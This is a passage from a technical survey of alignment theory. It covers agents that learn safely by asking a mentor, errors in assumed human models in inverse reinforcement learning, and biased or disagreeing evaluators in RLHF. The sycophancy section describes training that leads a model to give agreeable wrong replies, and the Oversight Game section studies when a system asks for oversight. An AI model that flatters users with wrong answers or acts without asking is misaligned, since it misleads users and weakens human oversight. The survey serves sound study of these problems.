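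Suppose L = 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, with 10,000 sections. The agent asks no question in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. It takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each adding an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe, because payoffs can't drop far within such narrow sections.

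### Two conditions that make learning possible

This construction needs a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complex. The positive result limits the complexity of the policy class (the set of policies the mentor might have) in one of two ways.

One condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes on the worst sequence of inputs, if it receives the right answer after each guess and the true policy is in the class. The class of rules that ban exactly one of the day's 96 quarter-hours has dimension 1, because the learner can guess "allowed" until it is wrong once, which reveals the ban. The dimension is infinite for speed limits because an adversary can keep choosing a speed inside the remaining range and declaring the learner's guess wrong.

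The other condition is a finite VC dimension together with smoothed inputs. An adversary may choose a new distribution for every input, but no set of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1 and speeds from 0 to 10 km/h, a band 0.1 km/h wide has a probability of at most 10%. This stops the adversary from concentrating inputs ever closer to the limit.

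A learner that makes few mistakes can still be unsafe. The learner in the quarter-hour example makes only one mistake, but that mistake is driving past the school at the forbidden time. The algorithm therefore has to limit the harm each mistake can do as well as the number of mistakes.

### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives them equal weight. It then follows a version of Hedge, a standard online learning method, with an added check for unfamiliar inputs:

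1. With a small probability p, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every candidate that disagrees.
2. Otherwise, pick a candidate at random in proportion to its weight and see which action it recommends.
3. Look for a recorded input within distance r for which the mentor chose the same action. If there is one, take the action. If not, ask the mentor and record the answer.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the loss from each mistake to Lr. The regret is at most the product of the two limits.

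Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, L = 1, the Littlestone dimension is 1, and there are a million steps. The algorithm then sets p = 10% and r = 0.0001. The analysis gives an average of at most 2,960 mistakes, for a regret of at most 0.30. With a billion steps, p falls to 3.2% and the bound on regret to 0.04. The agent becomes self-sufficient only in that it asks on a smaller share of steps, since the number of random questions rises from about 100,000 to 32 million. At ten seconds each, 100,000 questions take a person 278 hours.

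In general, leaving out logarithms and other constants, regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and questions grow as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

### Speed limits and hidden exceptions

A second algorithm by Plaut and colleagues handles speed limits with inputs in any order, despite their infinite Littlestone dimension. It divides the range of inputs into short intervals and asks a human once in each. When an interval has had many inputs, the algorithm splits it in half and asks again. For inputs between 0 and 1 and L = 1, the agent needs at most 100,000 questions to keep its regret below 1% over a million steps. Over 100 million steps, it needs at most a million questions.

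The algorithm doesn't use the fact that the rule is a speed limit. If it did, and speeds arrived at random, the agent would need to ask only about speeds between the highest it knows is allowed and the lowest it knows is forbidden. It would never make a mistake, and with a limit in the middle of the range, it would ask about 27 questions in a million steps.

A hidden exception is much harder to learn. Suppose the mentor acts differently in one of 10,000 sections, and departing from the mentor's choice in any section is fatal. An agent with 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of missing the exception, and if it does, it will almost certainly make a fatal mistake within a million steps. Plaut and colleagues use this case to prove that without local generalization, regret can approach 1 even with smoothed inputs and a VC dimension of 2. The case also assumes that the agent has no safe default.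 A robot that could always wait safely would avoid the catastrophe, but it might never deliver a parcel.

### Actions with lasting effects

So far the agent's only goal has been to avoid catastrophe, and it is compared with the mentor on the inputs the agent itself encounters. An agent that drove into a dead end could still score well by doing what the mentor would do there.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) measures an agent's regret as a mentor's total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same place but follow their own paths. If the mentor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 forever and the agent falls into a trap that gives 0, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1. The paper's algorithm keeps both regret and the number of questions to the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average regret and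 the share of steps with a question both approach zero as T grows. An agent that fell into the trap halfway through would lose about half the total reward, so the chance of this must also approach zero.

The proof starts from the guarantee about catastrophe. The agent never observes payoffs, so this guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including some that measure the risk of ending up in worse states than the mentor would. The regret in reward is therefore at most T + 1 times the regret in a version of the catastrophe problem that adds payoffs instead of multiplying them. Since the catastrophe regret shrinks as T grows, this bound grows more slowly than T. The result also requires advice from a similar state to lead to nearly the same distribution of next states.

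### Bayesian agents that ask for help

Earlier methods used explicit hypotheses about the world to decide when to ask. In Kosoy's method, each of N hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor. The agent samples a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If the advisor would never take that action under at least one of them, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor.

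The advisor must never enter a trap and must have some minimum chance of taking the best action. An advisor who picks safe actions at random can qualify, and the agent can learn to outperform them. The number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the planning horizon, so planning 10,000 times as far ahead takes about 10 times as many delegations. But the bound also grows at least as fast as N^(3/2), and the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

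*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many hypotheses. The agent collects the most probable models of the world until their total probability reaches β, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It defers to a mentor when the mentor would do sufficiently better under a randomly sampled model, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking the mentor goes to zero.

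This agent also tends to avoid doing anything unprecedented. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a robot crossing a railway. One possible model matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterward. No observation before E can rule this model out, so a pessimistic enough agent continues to take it into account. If w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the zero-reward model's probability relative to the true model's, the chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(cw).

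For w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping this chance below 1% requires β = 0.9999999. The designers don't have to describe E, but a program must be able to detect it within the computing limits of the agent's models. The protection applies equally to harmless new events, and it ends once E has happened, even if the mentor caused E. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on the total number of questions, and computing the agent's beliefs is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

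### When asking is worth the cost

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) treat asking as a decision with a downside. An existing AI system proposes an action, and a control layer chooses whether to go ahead or ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the system or oversee it. The human can change or stop the action only if the system asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati leave out any way to override a system that doesn't ask, because they want to study what makes it defer voluntarily.

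They prove that if the system gains by acting without asking, the human does not lose. The proof assumes that the human gains no separate benefit from more questions and that the interaction is a potential game, in which one shared function captures how each player's own changes affect that player's value. If both players have the same reward, these conditions hold automatically and the conclusion is immediate.

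In a grid-world test, an unsafe action lost 50 points, while asking and overseeing lost 0.1 each. If later effects are ignored, asking and overseeing together are worthwhile when they have more than a 0.4% chance of preventing a violation. The trained players eliminated violations, and each intervened on about 28% of steps. In a second test, language models handled tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and another language model played the human. The system asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. At the 99.4% rate, a system that faces 100 independent risky decisions has a 45% chance of failing to ask at least once.

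The players learned through simulated mistakes, and their reward already included a penalty for unsafe actions. The tests therefore show that a system can learn when to ask for oversight, but not that it can learn an unknown constraint without causing harm while learning it.

### How realistic the assumptions are

A safety guarantee relative to a mentor depends on how safe the mentor is. A mentor whose actions carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps, so an agent could match the mentor and still be dangerous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. The right mentor also depends on which failure is feared. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives the examples of a pilot for flying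 and a surgeon for surgery.

Cohen and Hutter note that people may avoid danger themselves but fail to recognize that an agent's unfamiliar plan leads to it. This is a reason to ask mentors what they would do rather than to approve a plan. But the mentor must answer before the situation changes, and a robot that stops in traffic to wait for advice may already be in danger.

The agent also has to know a policy class that contains the mentor's policy. If the class doesn't contain it, the number of mistakes is no longer limited. In the million-step example, the similarity check still limits each loss to 0.0001, but a million such losses could add up to 100. A probability is never more than 1, so a limit of 100 guarantees nothing about it.

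Similarity may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues discuss spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters on an X-ray, which would normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 millimeters, size alone is a bad measure of similarity, and a better description of the images would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or have the full description, but it must calculate distances to earlier cases perfectly. That amounts to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, which is still an open problem.

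A more detailed description of the situation can make local generalization more plausible, but it also increases the number of questions. If we ignore constants, the first algorithm asks on 10% of a million steps when one number describes the situation, and on 72% when ten numbers do. Reaching 10% with ten numbers would take 10⁴² steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably, but their bounds don't yet account for such a set.

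## When the assumed model of the human is wrong

All of these methods assume something about how people's behavior reflects what they want. Depending on the method, the assumption may be that a driver weighs routes by their reward, that an evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry model, or that a mentor names safe actions. If the assumption is false, more data can make the learner more confident in the wrong rule.

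### One behavior, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's skills and biases. The paper generously assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation and only has to work out which planner and reward function produce that behavior.

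Suppose a driver takes the medium route when it is open, takes the long route when it isn't, and never takes the short one.

| Explanation | Rewards for short, medium, long | How the driver chooses | Route of a robot that maximizes these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | −100, 9, 7 | Highest reward | Medium |
| Anti-rational | 100, −9, −7 | Lowest reward | Short |
| Rule-follower | 0, 0, 0 | Follows a fixed rule | Any |

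The three explanations predict the same choices, including when the medium route closes. Changing the environment can reduce ambiguity when the model of the driver is correct, but it doesn't help here because each explanation already accounts for the driver's choices in every situation. A robot that adopts the second set of rewards will drive through the schoolyard.

Every reward function fits every behavior, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if the planner could be anything, no policy is safe for the robot, because whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the driver's behavior makes the robot's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

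### Why simplicity does not settle the question

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the rule-follower or the anti-rational pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The rule-follower comes close to this minimum because its program needs only the behavior and a short instruction that sets all rewards to zero. The anti-rational pair needs only the rational pair's program and two minus signs. Penalizing slow programs doesn't rule out the rule-follower either, since it runs about as fast as a program for the behavior alone.

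Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the rule-follower, because a true account of a person would have to specify every bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of their argument is weaker, because if people's goals and biases generate their behavior, a complicated description of them may still be the shortest program for that behavior.

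The problem of the opposite reward doesn't depend on this conjecture, although small differences between programs of "similar length" could still matter. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so if the minus signs took ten extra bits, the prior would favor the rational driver by about 1,000 to 1. But in a programming language whose basic search command finds the lowest value, the rational driver might need the extra bits instead, and we can't tell which language to use by observing the driver.

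### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They point out that people often agree about each other's motives, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

Suppose we assume only that the person takes every available action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices will then infer a reward with the right optimal policy for that environment, given unlimited data, even if the person's mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. For example, if a driver takes the medium route on 60% of trips, the long one on 30% and the short one on 10%, the medium route must be the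 best. The assumption rules out both the anti-rational explanation and the zero reward.

The assumption fails when a bias leads a person to usually choose a worse action. If a driver usually takes the long route out of habit but would be happier with the medium one, the learner concludes that the long route is best. Observing more trips strengthens this conclusion.

The learner could ask the driver, but answering is also behavior, and an anti-rational driver might give the opposite of the true answer. The learner therefore has to assume that answers tend to be right. Under that assumption, one label on the schoolyard is evidence against the anti-rational explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports about their own values can also change with the order of the questions.

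Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has those cards. Her call fits either goal, though the two are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a computer program and we knew what its variables represented, we could check whether it calculated the odds or studied Bob's behavior. It is much harder to establish what the variables in a human brain represent.

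Skalse and Abate summarize two experimental studies that tried to model people more accurately. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases and rewards in separate steps, and found serious practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues (2021) used models from behavioral psychology and found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate one reduced them. Normative assumptions can therefore work in practice, but we need to know which inaccuracies are harmless.

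### A harmless error and a harmful one

In the Boltzmann model, β measures how consistently a person picks better options. A learner can assume any wrong value of β and still rank all policies correctly. Suppose the medium route is worth 1 more than the long one. A driver with β = 2 picks the medium route over the long one 88% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a difference of 2 instead of 1. It also doubles every other difference, so the ranking doesn't change.

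This holds only while the learner uses the inferred reward alone. If β is really 1 and the learner assumes 2, it infers that an objection worth 1 point is worth only 0.5. If someone then adds a bonus of 0.6 for fast delivery, the robot will override the objection.

A learner that uses the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly if the model is wrong only about β, but not if it is wrong about anything else. A learner that assumes the human behaves optimally has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way, even if it only needs to find the optimal policy.

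An error in the assumed discount factor can lead a robot to accept damage that a person would refuse. Suppose a driver gives up 1 point now to avoid some damage 100 steps later. If the driver's discount factor is 0.98, avoiding the damage must be worth at least 7.5 points to the driver. A learner that assumes 0.99 infers a minimum of only 2.7. A robot that relies on this minimum would accept the damage in exchange for 5 points received at the same time as the damage, but the driver would not.

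Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that, in general, no error in the assumed model of the human is small enough to be safe. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the learned reward can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance they describe as nearly unrelated rewards. The same is true if the assumption about how the environment works is slightly wrong.

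In the pharmacy example, an error of 0.01 in the assumed discount factor can change the robot's decision. With the true discount factor of 0.9, the pharmacy trip was worth 5.6 and the direct trip 5. A learner that assumes 0.89 could explain the driver's choices with a reward of 94.6 for reaching the pharmacy and −100 for the next step, since 94.6 − 0.89 × 100 = 5.6. With these rewards and the true discount factor, the pharmacy trip would be worth only 4.6, so the robot would drive straight to the clinic. If the learner limits each reward to between −10 and 10, its estimate for this trip can be off by at most 0.1, too little to change the decision. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among the candidates.

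Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed choice frequencies can cause a large error in the inferred reward. If a driver takes one of two routes 50.1% of the time but the observed frequency is 49.9%, the inferred preference is reversed. Estimating the frequency precisely enough to rule this out takes about a million observations. But their scale doesn't account for how strong a preference is, so this reversal counts as the largest possible error even though the driver hardly cares which route they take.

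### Unreliable labels in a few contexts

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) examines how much feedback a learner needs when labels are biased in only some contexts. Suppose a robot can pass a parked bus on the left or the right. In a fraction α of contexts, say at dusk, one side is better, but the learner doesn't know which. Evaluators' answers in those contexts differ from an even split by ε, so ε = 0.1 means a 60% to 40% split. In all other contexts, the answers are coin flips.

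Let γ be the average loss from choosing the wrong side at dusk, and η the loss the designer will accept. (These symbols are unrelated to the discount factor and the penalty strength.) In the latest version of the paper, the lower bound says that after n contexts, the expected loss in the worse of the two cases is at least

(γ/4) e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε).

Here artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and κ is about 8ε² when ε is small. For α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, κ is 0.081. Reducing the loss to γ/20 therefore takes at least 1,985 contexts.

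The upper bound assumes an oracle that flags every dusk context and no others. The learner asks for labels only in flagged contexts and follows the majority. The number of contexts that suffices is

(1 / (2αε²)) ln(γ/η).

For γ/η = 20, this is 5,000 × 3.00, or about 15,000 contexts. Only 1% of them are at dusk, so people supply about 150 labels.

Gaikwad's abstract describes an exponential barrier that the oracle overcomes, but the theorem doesn't establish one. The loss can shrink exponentially as n grows, so the required number of contexts grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. The lower bound also applies to a learner that already knows which contexts are at dusk. The oracle's benefit is clearer when compared with a majority over all contexts, where the dusk labels would shift the overall average by only 0.001 and the same calculation would require about 1.5 million labels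 instead of 150.

### What the oracle must know

A more serious problem with the setup is that no number of labels can show which side is better, even with perfect flags. Gaikwad defines the two cases so that evaluators favor the better side 60% of the time in one and 40% of the time in the other. If the left is better in the first case, 60% of answers are "left". If the right is better in the second, only 40% of answers are "right" and the other 60% are "left", so the labels look the same in both cases.

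The proof of the upper bound works only if evaluators choose the better option more often than the worse one. The figure of 15,000 therefore applies to evaluators who are right slightly more often than wrong. If evaluators were usually wrong, the oracle would also have to reveal the direction of their error, or the learner would need a better source of labels. With an expert who is always right, one dusk label would be enough, and the learner would find a dusk context after 100 draws on average.

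The learner needs more data when the oracle's flags are imperfect. According to Gaikwad's formula, an oracle that misses half of the dusk contexts doubles the number of draws to 30,000. The formula doesn't account for false alarms, which add 50/50 random labels to the majority vote. If the oracle flags every dusk context but also 5% of the others, the learner needs about 5,300 labels from 89,000 contexts.

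Gaikwad suggests building an oracle by looking for contexts where two preference models disagree or where a model predicts the labels badly. These methods can miss an error that all evaluators share, because both models will learn the error, agree with each other, and predict the labels well. Finding such an error requires some labels from a more reliable source.

### Random error and shared error

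Averaging removes mistakes that are independent from one judgment to the next, but not mistakes that all the judgments have in common. Suppose evaluators watch a video and estimate how far the robot is from a fence. Their individual errors have a standard deviation of s = 1 meter, and the camera angle makes everyone overestimate the distance by b = 0.5 meters. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the average of k estimates is

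√(b² + s²/k).

| Estimates averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 m |
| 4 | 0.71 m |
| 100 | 0.51 m |
| 10,000 | 0.50 m |

Estimates beyond the first hundred make almost no difference. Checking 16 estimates against a tape measure would reveal the shared error to within about 0.25 meters. Correcting for that error would then make the average of many new estimates about twice as accurate as the average of 10,000 uncorrected ones.

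With yes-or-no labels, an error that evaluators share can make the majority almost always wrong. If 150 independent evaluators are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 99% of the time, but if a misleading video lowers each evaluator's accuracy to 40%, the majority is wrong about 99% of the time. The evaluators agree equally well in both cases, so their agreement is not evidence that the majority is right.

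### When evaluators reward agreement

Evaluators of language models appear to share at least one such bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. When the user is mistaken, this bias can lead evaluators to approve a persuasive but wrong reply.

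Training can amplify a small bias of this kind. Suppose evaluators choose an agreeable wrong reply over a correct one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then assigns the wrong reply a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and more comparisons only make this estimate more precise. If the original model gives each reply half the time, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight 1 gives the wrong reply 60% of the time. Lowering the weight raises this to 88% at 0.2 and 98% at 0.1.

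Real training data mix this bias with other preferences, so the result is harder to predict. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarizes an analysis by Shapira and colleagues, who found that the direction of the change depends on whether agreement tends to go with higher learned reward in the original model's replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that most of the evidence for amplification in real models is observational. Such evidence often doesn't show whether the cause is the learned reward, the training algorithm or both.

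Developers can measure the bias directly by having evaluators compare replies to users who state a false belief, using questions with known answers. If evaluators choose the agreeable wrong reply in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate on such questions is roughly 50% to 70%.

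## When evaluators disagree

Averaging removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but not every disagreement is a mistake. Suppose the robot crosses a strip of pavement just inside the school gate on a Sunday. Most evaluators mark the trip as forbidden, but three mark it as allowed. Ana pressed the wrong button. Ben doesn't think the pavement counts as schoolyard. Carla knows that it does, but sees no harm in crossing an empty schoolyard.

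Collecting more labels will correct for Ana's mistake. Ben needs a clearer rule, because a thousand more labels would only measure how many people read the old rule as he does. Neither remedy works for Carla, who understands the rule and disagrees with it. Asking each of them again can help distinguish the three cases. Ana will probably change her answer, and Ben will change his once someone tells him where the schoolyard begins, but Carla will give the same answer.

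Agreement scores do not show whether evaluators disagree because of random slips or because they read the policy differently. In the Google study by Krause and Chang, pairs of experts who labeled unsafe ads reached a kappa of 0.78 on the harder task. If each expert flagged 40% of the ads, they gave different labels to about 11% of them. Random slips on 6% of all labels would produce that figure. A policy that is perfectly clear for 89% of the ads would also produce it if the two experts always read the policy differently for the rest.

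### Outvoting slips

Suppose each label is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority of n labels can be wrong only if the share of right labels falls at least p − 1/2 below its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2(p − 1/2)²).

The table uses δ = 0.05. A direct calculation gives smaller numbers than the formula, which has to cover the worst case.

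| Chance that a label is right | Labels by the formula | Labels by direct calculation | How often two evaluators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 3 | 82% |
| 70% | 38 | About 15 | 58% |
| 60% | 150 | About 65 | 52% |
| 55% | 600 | About 270 | 50.5% |

The last column is there because studies usually report agreement between evaluators, which is lower than each evaluator's accuracy. For example, two evaluators who agree 58% of the time may each be right 70% of the time.

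### Relabeling old cases or labeling new ones

A learner that wants a general rule doesn't need the right verdict on every case. In the city with 20 zones, 1,686 correct labels were enough to learn which zones are open with an error of at most 1%. Suppose instead that each label is right only 70% of the time, and the learner picks the rule that matches the most labels. A bad rule can win only if at least half the labels are wrong on the cases where it differs from the true rule. A standard bound on that probability shows that the number of cases must rise by a factor of

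1 / (1 − 2√(p(1 − p))),

which is about 12 for p = 0.7. If several people label each case and the learner keeps the majority verdict, p rises and the learner needs fewer cases.

| Labels per case | Cases | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,194 | 20,194 |
| 3 | 9,527 | 28,581 |
| 5 | 6,457 | 32,285 |

Labeling new cases is therefore better than relabeling existing ones if new cases cost nothing to prepare. But if preparing a case costs more than about 80% as much as labeling it once, collecting three labels per case is cheaper overall than collecting one.

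Relabeling also helps when violations are rare and individual verdicts matter. Suppose 1% of trips break the rule and evaluators mislabel 10% of violations and 10% of compliant trips. They will flag 10.8% of trips, and only one flag in twelve will be correct. Sending each flagged trip to a second person, and each trip flagged twice to a third, adds only about 13% to the number of labels. Of the trips with three flags, 88% are real violations. However, 27% of all violations are missed because one of the evaluators fails to flag them.

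### One split, two populations

Now suppose there are no slips, and 70% of people choose the short route over the medium one. Perhaps everyone mildly prefers the short route and would choose it 70% of the time. Or perhaps 70% of people always choose it, and the other 30% consider it forbidden. If each person answers once and anonymously, both populations produce independent answers with 70% in favor of the short route, so asking more people would not show which population is the real one.

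Asking each person twice helps distinguish the mild preference from fixed views. People with fixed views would always repeat their answer, whereas people with the mild preference would do so only 58% of the time. If six people all repeat their answers, we can reject the mild preference with 95% confidence, since six people with that preference would all repeat themselves only 3.8% of the time. People remember what they said, so it is better to ask about a similar trip later than to repeat the question.

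Two answers per person are not always enough to show whether some people refuse the short route altogether. For example, a tenth of people in one population might never choose it, while everyone else chooses it 77.8% of the time. In another population, half might choose it 46.7% of the time and half 93.3%. In both populations, the short route is chosen 70% of the time overall and the chance that one person chooses it twice is 54.4%, so two answers per person cannot distinguish them.

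Ten answers from each of 30 people can probably distinguish the two populations. The chance that at least one person never chooses the short route is 96% in the first population and 3% in the second. Even ten refusals from one person don't prove that they treat the short route as absolutely banned, because someone with a very strong preference against it would behave the same way.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot teach

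*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) looks for a single policy that maximizes the average reward over a whole population. The population is made up of types, each with its own reward function, and each type follows the Bradley-Terry model. In one example, 90% of people value reply 1 at 0.5 and reply 2 at 1. The other 10% also value reply 1 at 0.5, but they find reply 2 offensive and value it at −10. The average reward is 0.5 for reply 1 and −0.1 for reply 2, so the policy should favor reply 1.

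People still choose reply 2 in 56% of comparisons, because an offended person's objection, however strong, counts as only one rejection per comparison. People would also choose it 56% of the time if everyone valued it 0.24 more than reply 1. The same data therefore fit both a population that values reply 1 more on average and one that values reply 2 more.

Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are at least two options and two types of evaluator, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. One of their proofs concentrates the same average preference in fewer and fewer people. For example, if everyone values the medium route 1 point above the short one, they choose it 73% of the time. If 1% of people value it 100 points higher and the rest are indifferent, the average is still 1 point, but the rate falls to 50.5%. With 0.1% of people at 1,000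 points, it is 50.05%. Because the rate keeps getting closer to 50%, no fixed number of comparisons is enough for all of these populations.

When evaluators disagree, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward, ranks replies by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developers included, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 of the questions, a different mix of alternatives would change the ranking, and for 136 it would change the top choice.

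### Linking answers to people

A small amount of information about the evaluators improves matters. If the data show which two answers came from the same person, the learner can estimate how much people differ. Let m be the chance that a random person chooses reply 2, and J the chance that the same person chooses it twice. The variance of the reward gap across people is then approximately

(J − m²) / s²,

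where s is the slope of the logistic curve at the average gap. In the 70/30 example, J − m² is 0 if everyone has the same mild preference and 0.21 if everyone's view is fixed. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO, and in a small simulation the correction moved the policy toward the best one.

The approximation is poor for strong objections, which are the ones that matter for constraints. For the offensive reply, the formula gives a variance of about 0.67 even if the learner knows the average gap, but the true variance is 10.9. The formula assumes that individual gaps are fairly close to the average, and a gap of −10.5 is too far from it.

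If the developers go further and get a label from every type on every comparison, the best policy becomes learnable. But with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and is guaranteed to find the best one must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. This theorem covers losses that depend on the two replies only through the policy's probabilities. If ten types each independently choose the same reply 70% of the time, all ten agree on 2.8% of comparisons, so one usable comparison takes about 350 labels. If one type considers a reply forbidden and another always chooses it, they never agree on comparisons that include it, so those comparisons provide no usable data about the contested constraint.

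In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model and three simulated types of evaluator, using only unanimous comparisons raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the experimenters redrew the three types' answers for each pair until they all agreed, so this method also used more labels. To use fewer labels, Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward for each type and averaging the rewards afterwards. This discards no labels, but developers have to know which type each evaluator belongs to and train several models.

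### Protecting the worst-off group

Averaging evaluators' preferences can serve a small group badly. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead fits a reward for each group and picks the policy whose lowest group reward is highest. A small group's reward is then estimated less accurately, because the error bound by Zhu and colleagues depends only on the number of comparisons from that group. If the minority provides 1% of 100,000 comparisons, its error bound is ten times what it would be with all 100,000.

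*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) assumes that all groups judge answers by the same few traits, such as brevity or correctness, and differ only in how they weigh them. Everyone's comparisons therefore help to learn the traits. The paper's bound depends on the number of comparisons in the whole dataset instead of the number from one group, which would remove the minority's disadvantage. This cannot be right for very small groups, because if a group has supplied no comparisons, other people's answers don't show how it weighs the traits. The group still needs to supply far less data if only two weights have to be learned from it instead of a thousand.

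In the experiments, programs generated the preferences of a majority and a minority. The table shows the minority's average score when the learner fits separate rewards and when it shares traits between groups. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on math problems.

| Minority share of data | Film reviews, separate | Film reviews, shared | Math, separate | Math, shared |
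|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing a reward model helped on film reviews at every minority size. On math problems it helped when the minority was small, but minorities of 15% or more did better with their own reward model.

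Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how many extra comparisons it takes to identify the worst-off group. The number of extra comparisons grows at least as fast as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the next one, so halving Δ multiplies the number by at least 16. A learner that only has to find a good policy can skip most of these extra comparisons. If its estimate of every group's reward is accurate to within 0.01, so is its estimate of the lowest reward, even if it can't tell which of two nearly equal groups is worst off.

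Comparisons leave each group's zero point undetermined, which causes a deeper difficulty here. Suppose group A values the medium route at 2 and the long one at 0, while group B values them at 0 and 1. If we add 1 to both of B's values, the max-min rule picks the medium route (a minimum of 1 against 0). If we add 1 to both of A's values instead, it picks the long route. Neither change affects how either group compares the routes. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums of the groups' rewards, such as the average, avoid this problem. The max-min rule therefore needs an outside agreement on what counts as equally well off, such as setting "just acceptable" to zero for everyone.

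### The cost of reaching agreement

Evaluators could also talk to one another and try to settle their differences. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication this takes for N agents, who may be people or AI systems, and M objectives. The agents agree when, for every objective, any two of them estimate its expected value to within ε of each other, except with probability δ. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication has to exchange at least on the order of

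M N² log(1/ε)

bits. Twice as many objectives take twice as many bits, and twice as many agents take four times as many. If we ignore the unspecified constant, 100 evaluators and 10 objectives with ε = 0.01 need about 660,000 bits, or 6,600 yes-or-no answers from each evaluator. Nayebi concludes that people should settle on a small set of values for AI systems, because trying to encode all human values would be intractable.

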